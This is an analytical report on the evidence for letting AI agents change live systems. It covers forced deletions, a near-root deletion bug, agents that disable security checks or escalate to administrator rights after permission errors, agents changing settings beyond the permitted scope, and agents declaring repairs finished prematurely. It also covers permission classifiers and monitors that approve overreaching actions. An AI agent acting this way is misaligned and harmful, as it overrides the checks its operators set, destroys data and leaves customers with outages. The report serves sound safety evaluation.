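| | Forced deletions | Users | Deletions per user |
|---|---|---|---|
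| Agents | 23,655 | 235 | 100.7 |
| People | 5,458 | 306 | 17.8 |

Agents issued 4.3 times as many forced deletions as humans in total, and about 5.6 times as many per user. But they also issued commands of all kinds at 20.8 times the human rate, so deletions didn't necessarily make up a larger share of their commands. The logs don't record whether anyone wanted the deleted files. Agents create many temporary files, and deleting them is good practice. The researchers also acknowledge that people who use agents may do different work from those who don't.

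The researchers also had a more worrying finding about scripts, which often store a folder's name in a variable and then delete that folder. In 3.5 per cent of the agents' uses of one such command, the variable was empty, which turns "delete this folder" into "delete everything from the top of the file system". Current Linux tools normally refuse that exact command, but the target still depended on a value that nobody had checked. Agents also responded to permission errors by switching off security checks or retrying with administrator rights. The agent at PocketOS did something similar when it looked for another token.

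Cyera's count, *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), covers a wider range of harm. It draws on 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. Halamish and Tokarev used Claude to sort the records and then reviewed the results by hand, which left 344 verified cases. Of these, 188 involved no outside attacker. Cyera sells data security products, so it benefits if companies worry about such incidents.

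The collection is a useful catalogue of what can go wrong, but its totals are rough. Its three main categories add up to 218 incidents, not 188, and the report doesn't explain the difference. The categories include robotaxis that stopped in traffic and a trading program that lost money, as well as 65 cases of deleted data or code. Halamish and Tokarev also describe some of PocketOS's data as permanently lost, although Crane and Railway had reported its recovery a month earlier.

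Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, then a sharp rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. If ten times as many companies use agents, accidents could rise tenfold without any agent becoming more dangerous. Journalists and users may also have become quicker to report accidents, but Halamish and Tokarev expect many companies to keep theirs quiet.

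Calculating an accident rate requires the number of harmful changes and the total number of changes, counted over the same period for the same agents. The issue study and Cyera report harm but not the total number of changes, and the Harvard logs record activity but not harm. A company that runs its own agents could measure both. If 12 of 40,000 recorded changes had caused harm, the rate would be 0.03 per cent. The company could then compare that with the rate for its engineers' changes to the same systems.

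### Accidents without agents

That comparison matters because people and ordinary software also cause serious accidents. In January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, was trying to repair an out-of-date copy of the company's main database. The engineer meant to clear the copy's data but ran the deletion on the main server, and noticed after a second or two, when most of the data was already gone. GitLab's regular backups had been failing unnoticed, so the company restored a snapshot that happened to be about six hours old and lost the changes made since.

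This accident was much like the recent ones. A repair deleted the wrong target, and nobody had previewed the deletion or tested the backups. Approval by a second engineer might have prevented it, and so might a server that refused to delete a live database. These safeguards also help organisations that don't use agents.

The AWS outage of October 2025 was much larger than anything on record for Kiro. It lasted 15 hours and took many companies' services offline, including ChatGPT, according to the Financial Times. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes that Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software. Two copies of a program that managed network addresses were running, and one was late and applied an outdated plan. The other then deleted that plan in a routine clean-up, which left a major database service without a working address.

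Engineers, not a language model, had built those actions in advance, as supporters of fixed actions recommend, and the program had run for a long time without causing such an outage. Actions that people have built and tested can still combine badly.

Agents do add some risks. The GitLab engineer stopped within seconds, whereas Grigorev's agent finished the destruction and had to be asked where the database was. Few engineers would search unrelated files for a token to delete storage that nobody had mentioned. A company can also run hundreds of copies of one agent, all with the same weaknesses, while its engineers tend to make different mistakes.

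### When two safeguards miss the same change

Most of these accidents got past more than one safeguard, which raises the question of how much protection each extra one provides. Suppose that a reviewer misses 30 per cent of bad changes and a policy check misses 20 per cent. These figures are invented for the example. If the two fail independently, the share that gets past both is:

```
0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06
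```

Of 100 bad changes, 30 would get past the reviewer. The policy check would then stop 24 of those, and the other six would reach the live system.

But the second figure in that sum should be the share that the policy check misses among the changes the reviewer has already missed. If a change is hard for both to recognise, that share will be higher than 20 per cent. Suppose it is 50 per cent:

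```
0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15
```

Now 15 bad changes get through. In the worst case, the reviewer misses all 20 bad changes that the policy check misses. The reviewer then stops nothing that the policy check wouldn't, despite catching 70 per cent of bad changes when working alone. In the best case, the reviewer catches all 20, and none gets through.

Safeguards failed together in several of the accidents. PocketOS kept its backups in the volume they were meant to protect, so one request deleted both. Grigorev's snapshots disappeared with his database for a similar reason. In the Claude Opus 5 case, if a reviewer and a rule had both judged the command by its name, they would probably both have treated "diff" as harmless.

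An organisation can reduce the overlap by basing its safeguards on different information. In the snapshot example, if the tags were missing, a preview that grouped deletions by tag would fail along with the production rule. Combining the preview with the limit of 15 deletions would be safer, because the limit doesn't depend on tags.

The calculation also depends on how good each safeguard is by itself. An organisation can test a policy check by giving it changes it should reject. It is harder to measure how many bad changes a person would miss, especially one who has already approved dozens of good ones that day.

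## Do reviewers catch bad changes?

An approval gate protects a live system only if the reviewer rejects bad changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accept 93 per cent of the prompts asking for permission to run a command or edit a file. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the share at 97 per cent.

These acceptance rates can't show that users approve commands without reading them. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 commands and 10 of them are dangerous. A perfect reviewer rejects only those 10 and accepts 99 per cent. A reviewer who rejects 70 commands at random has a lower acceptance rate, 93 per cent, but on average catches fewer than one of the 10 dangerous commands.

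A better measure is the detection rate, the share of bad changes that reviewers reject. It can't be calculated from ordinary records, because nobody knows how many bad changes reviewers missed. Researchers therefore plant bad changes among good ones and count how many of them reviewers reject.

### Experiments with planted mistakes

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in a test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. (The command never ran, whatever they chose.)

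The testers also got worse as they went on, blocking about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people who have approved many prompts stop reading them. But the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, which could explain some of the drop. The testers also had little to lose, because the projects weren't their own. Anthropic published the result while announcing that an automatic check would replace most of these prompts.

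Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents for approval, but only 3 per cent of its permission requests. Users may reject a plan just because they want a different design, so the 39 per cent isn't a detection rate either. Still, the difference suggests that people engage more with a proposal in ordinary language than with a command. In the snapshot example, closer attention to the plan would have missed the problem, which was in the script.

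Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave people more to review and more time. Their 36 participants each completed six small Python tasks with an agent that wrote the code. In two tasks the code was correct, and in two it had a fault that made the supplied checks fail. In the other two it had a silent defect, meaning that the code passed the checks but broke a stated requirement. The instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functions.

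Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a reviewer's confidence does not indicate whether a change is safe.

Reviewers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Part of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code, so we can't conclude that five more minutes of reading would have caught the rest. The seven advanced programmers resolved 57 per cent of their silent defects, compared with 17 per cent for the six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

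Neither experiment involved a change to a live system. An engineer who reviews a pull request in the morning is probably more like the Python programmers. An engineer who gets a prompt in the middle of other work is closer to Anthropic's testers, and an incident at night may produce many such prompts.

### Why attention fades

Psychologists studied automation bias long before language models and found that people may accept a machine's recommendation instead of looking for evidence themselves. Dissanayake and colleagues also cite work on complacency, in which people monitor a system less because it has been reliable, and Bainbridge's "ironies of automation". One irony is that people who hand over routine work lose the practice they need when the automation fails. For example, an engineer who has approved a hundred restarts may not have diagnosed a failing server in months.

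Checking less can be a sensible response to a good agent. If 99 of its 100 changes are right, a careful review takes several minutes and usually finds nothing wrong. In interviews before the experiment, one person said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." But the one wrong change may delete a database, and a run of good changes gives the reviewer little reason to expect it.

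A visible failure seems to restore participants' attention only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is imprecise, but it fits the idea that people can relax after a single success.

### When output doubles

Agents also increase the number of changes that people have to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change didn't rise.

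Over the same period, the company's total pull requests roughly tripled, but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The steady share of reversals doesn't show whether the missing human reviews mattered, because it reflects only the mistakes that someone noticed and fixed by restoring the old code. Those reviews may never have caught much, the automated reviews may have caught what people used to catch, or the agents' code may have been good.

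Developers often correct a fault with a new change instead. At the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer made bug fixes 2.6 times as often as before, and pull requests of all kinds 1.8 times as often. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. They found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, which is slight evidence against a large increase in new faults.

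Although the share of changes that were reversed held steady, reversals per developer rose 1.4-fold by the same estimate. If each reversal followed a service disruption, customers would have had more disruption, even though the average change was no riskier.

He and colleagues accept that reversals miss defects, incidents and hard-to-maintain code, and they claim only to have found no sudden drop in quality. For remediation, the largest gap is damage that restoring the old code can't repair, such as the loss of the 19 production snapshots.

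Review has thinned at more than one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in the public code of 224 organisations that develop AI, changes with traceable AI use were less likely than others to get a human review, typically by 8.1 percentage points. Between early 2024 and June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36 per cent of their earlier level on these changes and to 46 per cent on changes with no sign of AI use, so the strain may have spread to all the code that reviewers handle. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without any explicit review.

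### Models as reviewers

A model doesn't get tired, and it can check every command. Since August 2026, Claude Code's default on most individual and team plans has been auto mode, in which a model that Anthropic calls a classifier allows or blocks the agent's riskier actions. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decisions.

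The classifier works in two stages. A fast first stage gives a yes or no answer and leans towards blocking. A slower second stage reasons about whatever the first has flagged. Anthropic published error rates in both directions:

| | Ordinary actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real overreaching actions allowed (of 52) | Artificial data leaks allowed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
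| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more bad actions through. The 17 per cent miss rate comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate is plausibly between about 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For instance, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history. People can make the same mistake when they approve a plan and assume their approval covers the script.

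In the experiment with paid testers, the newer classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. Of the 116 it allowed, the testers caught only six. Having a person review the commands the classifier allowed would have cut the share of dangerous commands that got through from 11.0 to 10.4 per cent. If the classifier and the testers had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16, so the two tended to miss the same commands.

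Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This makes sense for an engineer who knows the system and reads each change carefully, but much less for someone who behaves like the average tester.

Newer figures for operations work are far worse. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran three coding agents on 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. The agents' built-in checkers approved between 54 and 93 per cent of the actions that went beyond what the user was supposed to have authorised, and blocked 10 to 37 per cent of the authorised ones. There was no clear statistical evidence that the checkers could tell the two apart.

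Much of the fault lay in the requests. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The correct answer allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't say so. Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A careful person who didn't already know the rules would have missed many of these actions too.

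The researchers then added one sentence to each request that gave the permitted environment, owner and component, and had the checkers judge the same actions again:

| Agent | Unauthorised actions approved, before and after | Authorised actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67%, then 8% | 42%, then 2% |
| Codex | 92%, then 20–26% | 10%, then 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80%, then 20% | 29%, then 2% |

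Stronger models didn't reliably help without that sentence. Claude Opus 5.5 seemed to help, but only because it refused to answer at the second stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. The checkers' answers also varied between runs. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of its 24 unauthorised actions in the first run, and 10 and 16 in two repeats with the same requests.

Even a clear limit didn't always determine whether Codex's checker approved an action. The checker rates both how well the user has authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run with the added sentence, it rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only medium in risk, and approved 16 of them. Its reasons usually mentioned that the action was small or easy to reverse. An organisation that wants firm limits would have to stop the checker from trading them off against risk.

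### When several agents share the checking

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that a company can make up for an unreliable model by adding more copies of it. The study compared one agent working alone with a team of nine copies of the same model, one acting as manager and eight as programmers. In one task, the agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch nearly all the cases and keep costs low, but doing both was impossible.

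With Claude Opus 4.7, the team's software caught 36 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the test, the gap was 59 points. Two less capable models had gaps of one and five points. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so a model's general ability doesn't predict how well a team of its copies will behave.

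The main cause in the sepsis task was diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, to discover that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem once they found it. These three differences statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap in the sepsis task, but much less of the gap in the news task.

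Adding reviewers didn't reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried separate reviewers, peer review among programmers, and review by the manager, each with and without instructions to consider safety. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any part of it, and also have the manager write a safety document for everyone before work began.

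The experiment tested only Anthropic's models, and the agents were building software, not approving repairs. But remediation products increasingly divide work in a similar way: one agent diagnoses a fault, another writes the fix and a third reviews it. Each agent could do its own part well while none checked how the fix would affect the rest of the system. The verifier model that reduced harm in Bindschaedler's simulation had a clearer task, because it judged each finished plan just before the plan was carried out.

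### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

One remedy is to ask people to review only risky changes. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request, and finds that asking for review of every change can be less safe than asking less often. The result depends on how quickly the reviewer is assumed to tire.

Anthropic's figures allow a rough check. Suppose a filter picks out 89 per cent of dangerous commands and passes them to a fresh reviewer who catches 17 per cent:

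```
0.89 × 0.17 = 0.15
```

This is three times the 5 per cent that a tired reviewer catches when the agent asks about everything. But blocking every change the filter flagged would stop 89 per cent. Sending flagged changes to a person helps only if the person reads them much more carefully than the testers did, and it is unclear whether a warning would make them do so.

The one direct test on people found no benefit from asking them to review fewer actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as permanently deleting an old timesheet. People who had to decide on all 18 blocked 59.6 per cent of those seven. In another group, a model approved eight harmless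 actions and people decided on only the other ten. They blocked 53.9 per cent of the seven, a difference that could easily be chance. However, people spent only about two minutes making decisions, which is hardly long enough for anyone to tire.

A third group wrote rules in advance and blocked only 40 per cent of unwanted actions. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Many written rules escalate decisions to a person in this way, which stops an unwanted action only if that person rejects it.

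Showing reviewers a change's effects instead of its code has stronger support, but that support comes from tests on models. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built Caper, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and records what happens. A model then reads a short report of the files changed, the secrets read and the connections attempted, and keeps or discards the result. In their example, the same clean-up command deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file that the command doesn't mention, so a reviewer who saw only the command couldn't tell which it would delete.

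In 102 tasks, an innocent-looking command ran a tool that would delete or overwrite an important file. Harm occurred in 7.8 per cent of these tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3 per cent with each of six existing systems. When the same commands ran harmless tools, Caper wrongly blocked 1.0 per cent of them. On a broader set of 682 tasks, harm occurred in 6.7 per cent with Caper and in at least 14.8 per cent with each of the other systems.

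People would probably benefit from such reports too, but Wu and colleagues didn't test this. Caper also couldn't preview the snapshot script properly. Its isolated copy has no network access, so the report would show an attempt to contact the cloud provider but not the 31 snapshots. The script would still need a preview against the real account.

A third remedy is to make the reviewer name the target. Before seeing the script, the engineer would type "staging orders database", and software would compare this with the list of snapshots due for deletion. The 19 production snapshots wouldn't match, so the script wouldn't run. A reviewer who had already seen the script could just copy the name from it. None of these experiments tested this method on people. The nearest evidence is the sentence that Yang, Zhou and colleagues added to each request, which did a similar job for model reviewers. When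 they ran the whole tasks again with that sentence, the agents proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 runs. But the researchers took each sentence from the correct answer, and a busy engineer might leave something out.

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, adds that a reviewer can seem ineffective when the approval screen has hidden the evidence, which would be a reason to fix the screen before blaming or replacing the reviewer. Jarmak also wants every gate tied to the software that runs the change, so that a rejection stops it. Both points are sensible, but they are advice rather than trial results.

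Almost all the measurements in this section come from programming or office tasks. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* warns against treating a safeguard as proven in operations because it worked in another field. It also finds less evidence about agents that change systems than about agents that only read them.

A company could measure how well its reviewers catch bad changes by occasionally planting one at the approval gate, with software to stop it from ever running. This may also help the reviewers improve. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results halfway through the experiment, the share of silent defects the participants resolved rose from 28 to 51 per cent, though practice may explain some of the gain. One planted change a week would give about 50 results in a year, enough to distinguish a team that catches 14 per cent of bad changes from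 one that catches 40 per cent.

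## Are automated repairs good enough to justify write access?

If reviewers miss many bad changes, an organisation that gives an agent write access accepts some damage in return for faster repairs. Whether this is a good trade depends on how often the repairs work, how much time they save and how much harm the bad ones do. Researchers have measured only the first of these well, and only on test systems.

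### How researchers test a repair

Most repair tests use a running application with simulated users. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, built 90 problems of this kind on Kubernetes. In one of them, part of a social network has the wrong network port in its settings, so users' requests fail. The test has four steps:

1. Software starts the application, sends it traffic and injects the fault, in this case by changing the port.
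2. The agent investigates. It can read measurements, logs and records of requests, and can run any Kubernetes command.
3. The agent submits a written diagnosis. A language model compares this with the true cause by answering nine yes-or-no questions.
4. The agent repairs the system and submits again. Software then checks whether the fault is gone and whether the application is healthy.

Success is judged by the state of the system, so an agent gains nothing by reporting a repair it didn't make. But the check can be too easy to pass. Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) note in *Incident-Arena* that AIOpsLab accepts a repair if every service is running afterwards, and ITBench accepts one if the alert has cleared. STRATUS's results showed that a restart was often enough to pass ITBench's check.

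### Finding the cause and fixing the fault

Clark and colleagues ran each agent three times on every problem, then repeated the tests with noise, meaning brief, harmless disturbances such as an unrelated program crashing and restarting. Each cell below shows the success rate without noise, followed by the rate with it.

| Agent and model | Found the cause | Fixed the fault | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
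| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5%, 51.5% | 78.5%, 61.1% | 54.8%, 39.6% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4%, 38.1% | 40.4%, 41.9% | 27.4%, 26.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6%, 62.6% | 75.6%, 76.3% | 60.7%, 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0%, 59.3% | 63.7%, 61.9% | 53.3%, 45.9% |

Without noise, STRATUS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 fixed 78.5 per cent of the faults, but it both fixed the fault and diagnosed it correctly in only 54.8 per cent of runs. About three in ten of its successful repairs therefore followed a wrong diagnosis. Sometimes an agent recognised a symptom and applied a common remedy that happened to work, and sometimes it kept trying until the failure stopped. STRATUS averaged 3.8 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one, and on a live system each extra attempt is another change that customers might notice.

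A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a good repair. In SREGym, agents that had found the cause fixed the fault between 68 and 89 per cent of the time. Fu and colleagues cite a worse result from another test, R2Act, in which 39.5 to 62.0 per cent of correctly diagnosed incidents received an invalid repair. An engineer who finds a plan's diagnosis convincing should therefore check the proposed change separately before approving it.

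The older tests are probably much easier for newer models. Clark and colleagues took 34 problems from AIOpsLab and ITBench. Without noise, STRATUS fixed 83.3 per cent of them with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 46.1 per cent with Kimi K2.5, while Claude Code fixed 71.6 per cent and Codex 66.7 per cent. With the older GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 18 of 31 repair problems (58 per cent) from the same two tests, although the checks were different.

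The agents did less well on 13 problems with kinds of failure that the older tests lacked. Claude Code fixed 74.4 per cent of these, STRATUS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 fixed 59.0 per cent, and Codex fixed 41.0 per cent. In one problem, a machine had intermittent disk read errors. STRATUS and Claude Code attributed the failure to the application's error handling, and neither proposed checking the disk in any run.

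ORCA-bench, another recent test, does not score repairs because agents only diagnose faults from recorded data. According to Fu and colleagues, the weakest model invented an implausible cause in 40 per cent of its reports. ORCA-bench also includes 195 tasks with no fault at all. Most repair tests lack such tasks, so they do not penalise an agent that always changes something. On a live system, the same agent might alter a healthy service after every false alarm.

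### Side effects and repairs that don't last

Fu and colleagues compared 13 benchmarks and found no sign that AIOpsLab, ITBench or SREGym checks for damage elsewhere in the system or retests a repair after a restart. They designed Incident-Arena to do both. It has 20 tasks on three applications: an online shop, a business-management system and a chat service modelled on Slack. Each agent has an hour. When the agent finishes, software keeps sending traffic for three minutes, then restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again. The repair passes only if the service stays healthy, protected data is intact and the agent has changed nothing outside a permitted list.

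GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 64.3 per cent of its runs at its most successful reasoning setting. Averaged over all settings, it passed 59 per cent, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54 per cent and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 44 per cent. The other seven models passed between 26 and 39 per cent. More reasoning hardly helped. For the eight models with five settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2 per cent at the lowest setting to 43.8 per cent at the highest, while the average cost of a run more than doubled.

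The reasons for failure matter more to someone considering write access. In 448 of the 3,000 runs, or about 15 per cent, the agent changed a setting that the task didn't permit. Most of these settings were in a different part of the system from the fault. Not every such change would do harm, but an approved plan wouldn't have covered any of them. In 782 runs, the repair was in place when the agent finished but didn't survive a restart or the next trigger.

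Agents often made the right changes and still failed. In 1,638 runs, the agent carried out every action in the reference solution, but only 59 per cent of them passed. About half of the failed runs failed only because the service hadn't recovered when the agent declared the job done. For example, the agent had fixed the cause of a queue but hadn't cleared the backlog. Most of the rest failed a safety check. In 38 runs, the agent corrected the limit on database connections and later raised it above its safe maximum.

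Temporary credentials for a single approved operation, like those AWS uses, would prevent an agent from spoiling its own repair in this way. They would also make it ask for approval again before clearing the backlog, which might be right, since clearing a queue can mean deleting customers' orders.

None of these scores includes a human baseline. Fu and colleagues mention one from DBA-Bench, a test of database repairs. Human administrators safely repaired 93.4 per cent of the faults in that test, compared with 17.9 per cent for the best automated method. Databases may be unusually hard for agents, but a bad database repair can do permanent damage.

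### Several faults at once

In most repair tests, the agent handles one incident at a time, is told that something is wrong and starts each time with a clean system. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai et al., 2026) removed these advantages. The researchers injected about 60 faults into a running application over an hour, with around six active at any moment. Software woke the agent every two minutes and gave it the alert history. The researchers removed each fault after four to 12 minutes, and a repair counted only if the agent made it before then.

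The most successful method, a set of fixed rules with no language model, repaired 2.4 per cent of the faults in time. The agents used Kimi K2.5 or GPT-5.6 Luna, which are not the strongest models available, and Tian and colleagues deliberately made the hour much worse than a normal one. In runs with only five faults, one agent completely handled 16.7 per cent of them.

The study's measure of harm is more useful. Tian and colleagues estimated how many user requests failed or were slow, then compared this with a run in which nobody intervened. A score above 100 per cent means that the agent left users worse off than if it had done nothing. Scores ranged from 77.4 to 150.5 per cent, and six of the 18 combinations of agent and model scored above 100.

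Small differences from 100 per cent mean little here. One agent scored 92.8 per cent although it apparently made no changes, which suggests that chance can move the score by several points. A score of 150.5 per cent is harder to attribute to chance. The agent with that score got 93.5 per cent with the other model, so a company can't assume that an agent's safety record will hold after a change of model.

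### Evidence from real operations

A test system has no customers, and its faults are ones that researchers knew how to create. Zhao and colleagues therefore grade research on operations agents by where the testing took place:

| Grade | Type of evidence | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A design or proposal | That the idea is coherent |
| E1 | A benchmark, including injected faults | Which method does better on those faults |
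| E2 | Past production incidents, replayed offline | How well a method handles realistic cases, with hindsight |
| E3 | Deployment or a user study | That people use the system |
| E4 | A controlled comparison in production | Whether outcomes improved, and at what cost |

Of 22 audited systems that use language models, 14 only advise, 6 investigate without changing anything, and 2 can make changes. Those two are STRATUS, which has benchmark evidence (E1), and Nissist, which follows a team's troubleshooting guides. Nissist carries out the steps that its tools support and leaves the rest to engineers. Its evidence is a study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents (E3). Neither system has a controlled comparison in production.

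None of the 22 systems is at level L3, where a person approves each action before the agent takes it. AWS's agent works in much the same way, and Microsoft recommends a similar mode for production incidents, so the audit includes no evaluated example of the most widely recommended arrangement. Zhao and colleagues excluded products known only from marketing, and vendors may have unpublished results.

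Evidence becomes weaker as agents gain authority because, as Zhao and colleagues explain, an agent that acts exposes the live system to the errors researchers want to measure. Researchers can use thousands of old incidents with known causes to test an agent that only gives advice, but those incidents can't show what would have happened if an agent had restarted a different service. To find out, someone has to let the agent act, and customers suffer if it is wrong. The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* found the same pattern in a separate review of 185 records.

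### Narya: fifteen months on real machines

One older system does have the strongest grade of evidence, though it doesn't use a language model. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes Narya, which Microsoft ran in Azure for 15 months. Narya predicts which physical machines are about to fail and tries to protect the customers' virtual machines on them.

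They give an example of what can happen without such protection. Software predicted with 70 per cent probability that a machine hosting 16 virtual machines would fail, but nothing acted on the warning. The machine crashed 31 hours later. By then it hosted 17 virtual machines, which were offline for about an hour and a quarter before the system recreated them elsewhere.

Narya can choose from a short list of actions. It can move virtual machines to another host while they are running, restart the host's operating system while preserving their memory, keep new customers off the machine, or do nothing. Engineers had previously applied one fixed plan to every predicted failure. Narya instead ran experiments:

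1. For each kind of warning, it assigned machines at random to different actions. A machine that triggered the same warning again received the same action, so that the groups stayed separate.
2. It counted interruptions to customers' virtual machines for 10 to 30 days, including any on the hosts that received the moved ones.
3. It applied the action with the fewest interruptions more widely, and tested again if results later got worse.

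Microsoft's main measure was the number of interruptions per 100 virtual machines per year:

```
rate = interruptions / total days of running × 365 × 100
```

Over nine experiments in production, Narya reduced virtual machine interruptions by an average of 26 per cent compared with the fixed plan. Levy and colleagues estimate that choosing the best action every time would have reduced them by 35 per cent. If virtual machines ran for a combined 200,000 days and had 50 interruptions, the rate would be about 9.1 interruptions per 100 years of running time, and a 26 per cent reduction would lower it to about 6.8.

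This measurement was possible because Narya repeated a short list of actions on many machines, which let Microsoft compare groups. Microsoft could also risk trying an inferior action on real customers because the likely harm was an interruption, not the loss of a database. Engineers also set limits, such as a cap on how many machines in a cluster Narya could take out of use at once for the same warning.

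An agent that writes a new script for every incident never repeats an action exactly, so Narya's method can't show which of its scripts is best. But a company could still randomly assign half of its routine alerts to the agent and half to engineers, then compare the length of the outages and the damage in each group. This would show the company whether the agent handles these alerts as well as its engineers do, although rare disasters would take a very long time to show up.

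The result supports automation within narrow limits, but it gives little reason to expect the same from an agent with a command line. The study compared Narya with an older automatic policy, so it doesn't show whether Narya did better than engineers would have.

### Do agents shorten real outages?

Good evidence on recovery times in deployed use is scarce, and none of the 22 systems in the audit has a controlled measurement. Microsoft's *Azure's shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime* credits Narya's successor, which began operating in 2024, with a further reduction in reboots of more than 36 per cent. Microsoft is reporting on its own system, and the figure measures reboots, not how long customers waited for a repair.

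In SREGym's tests without noise, average repair times ranged from about six minutes for Codex to 22 minutes for STRATUS with Kimi K2.5. In Incident-Arena's tests, agents took their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes. An engineer woken at night might need longer than that to start work. But neither study timed engineers on the same faults, so the results don't show how many minutes an agent would save.

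A company that measures this itself needs to be careful about which incidents it counts. If the agent handles simple restarts and passes the difficult faults to people, its average recovery time will be much shorter than theirs even if the agent saves no time. Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting how many eligible incidents an agent attempted, as well as how many it resolved.

### The rush to patch

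AI has also increased the number of repairs organisations need to make, because it now finds security flaws quickly and cheaply. Attackers may use a flaw before the organisation has installed the patch. According to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), the security company Qualys counted more than 1,200 flaws that Microsoft had addressed in November 2026, nearly 20 times the number in the same month a year earlier. Yuval Itzchakov, who runs technology at another security company, told Reuters, which supplied the article, that emergency patches go into core systems within hours, often without full testing.

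Hurried patches can cause outages. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, covers a series of failures in a single month at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA). Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, attributed the NSA's outage to patching. AI had helped find flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. An alert about the flaws led to urgent updates, and some systems did "not come back up" as expected.

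There is little evidence of a wider connection. The government and the companies say the outages are not linked to one another or to a cyberattack. Microsoft blamed its outage partly on a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, and ruled out AI as the cause. The NSA mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance". Grantham-Philips and colleagues don't report that an AI agent installed any of the patches.

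Supporters of write access could reasonably argue that people can't install 20 times as many patches at the old speed. But writing and installing a patch faster doesn't make it any quicker to find out whether it breaks something. If organisations are already skipping tests to save time, an agent that installs patches in minutes could spread a faulty one more widely before anybody notices. An agent that ran the missing tests on a staging system would relieve some of the pressure on staff without access to production.

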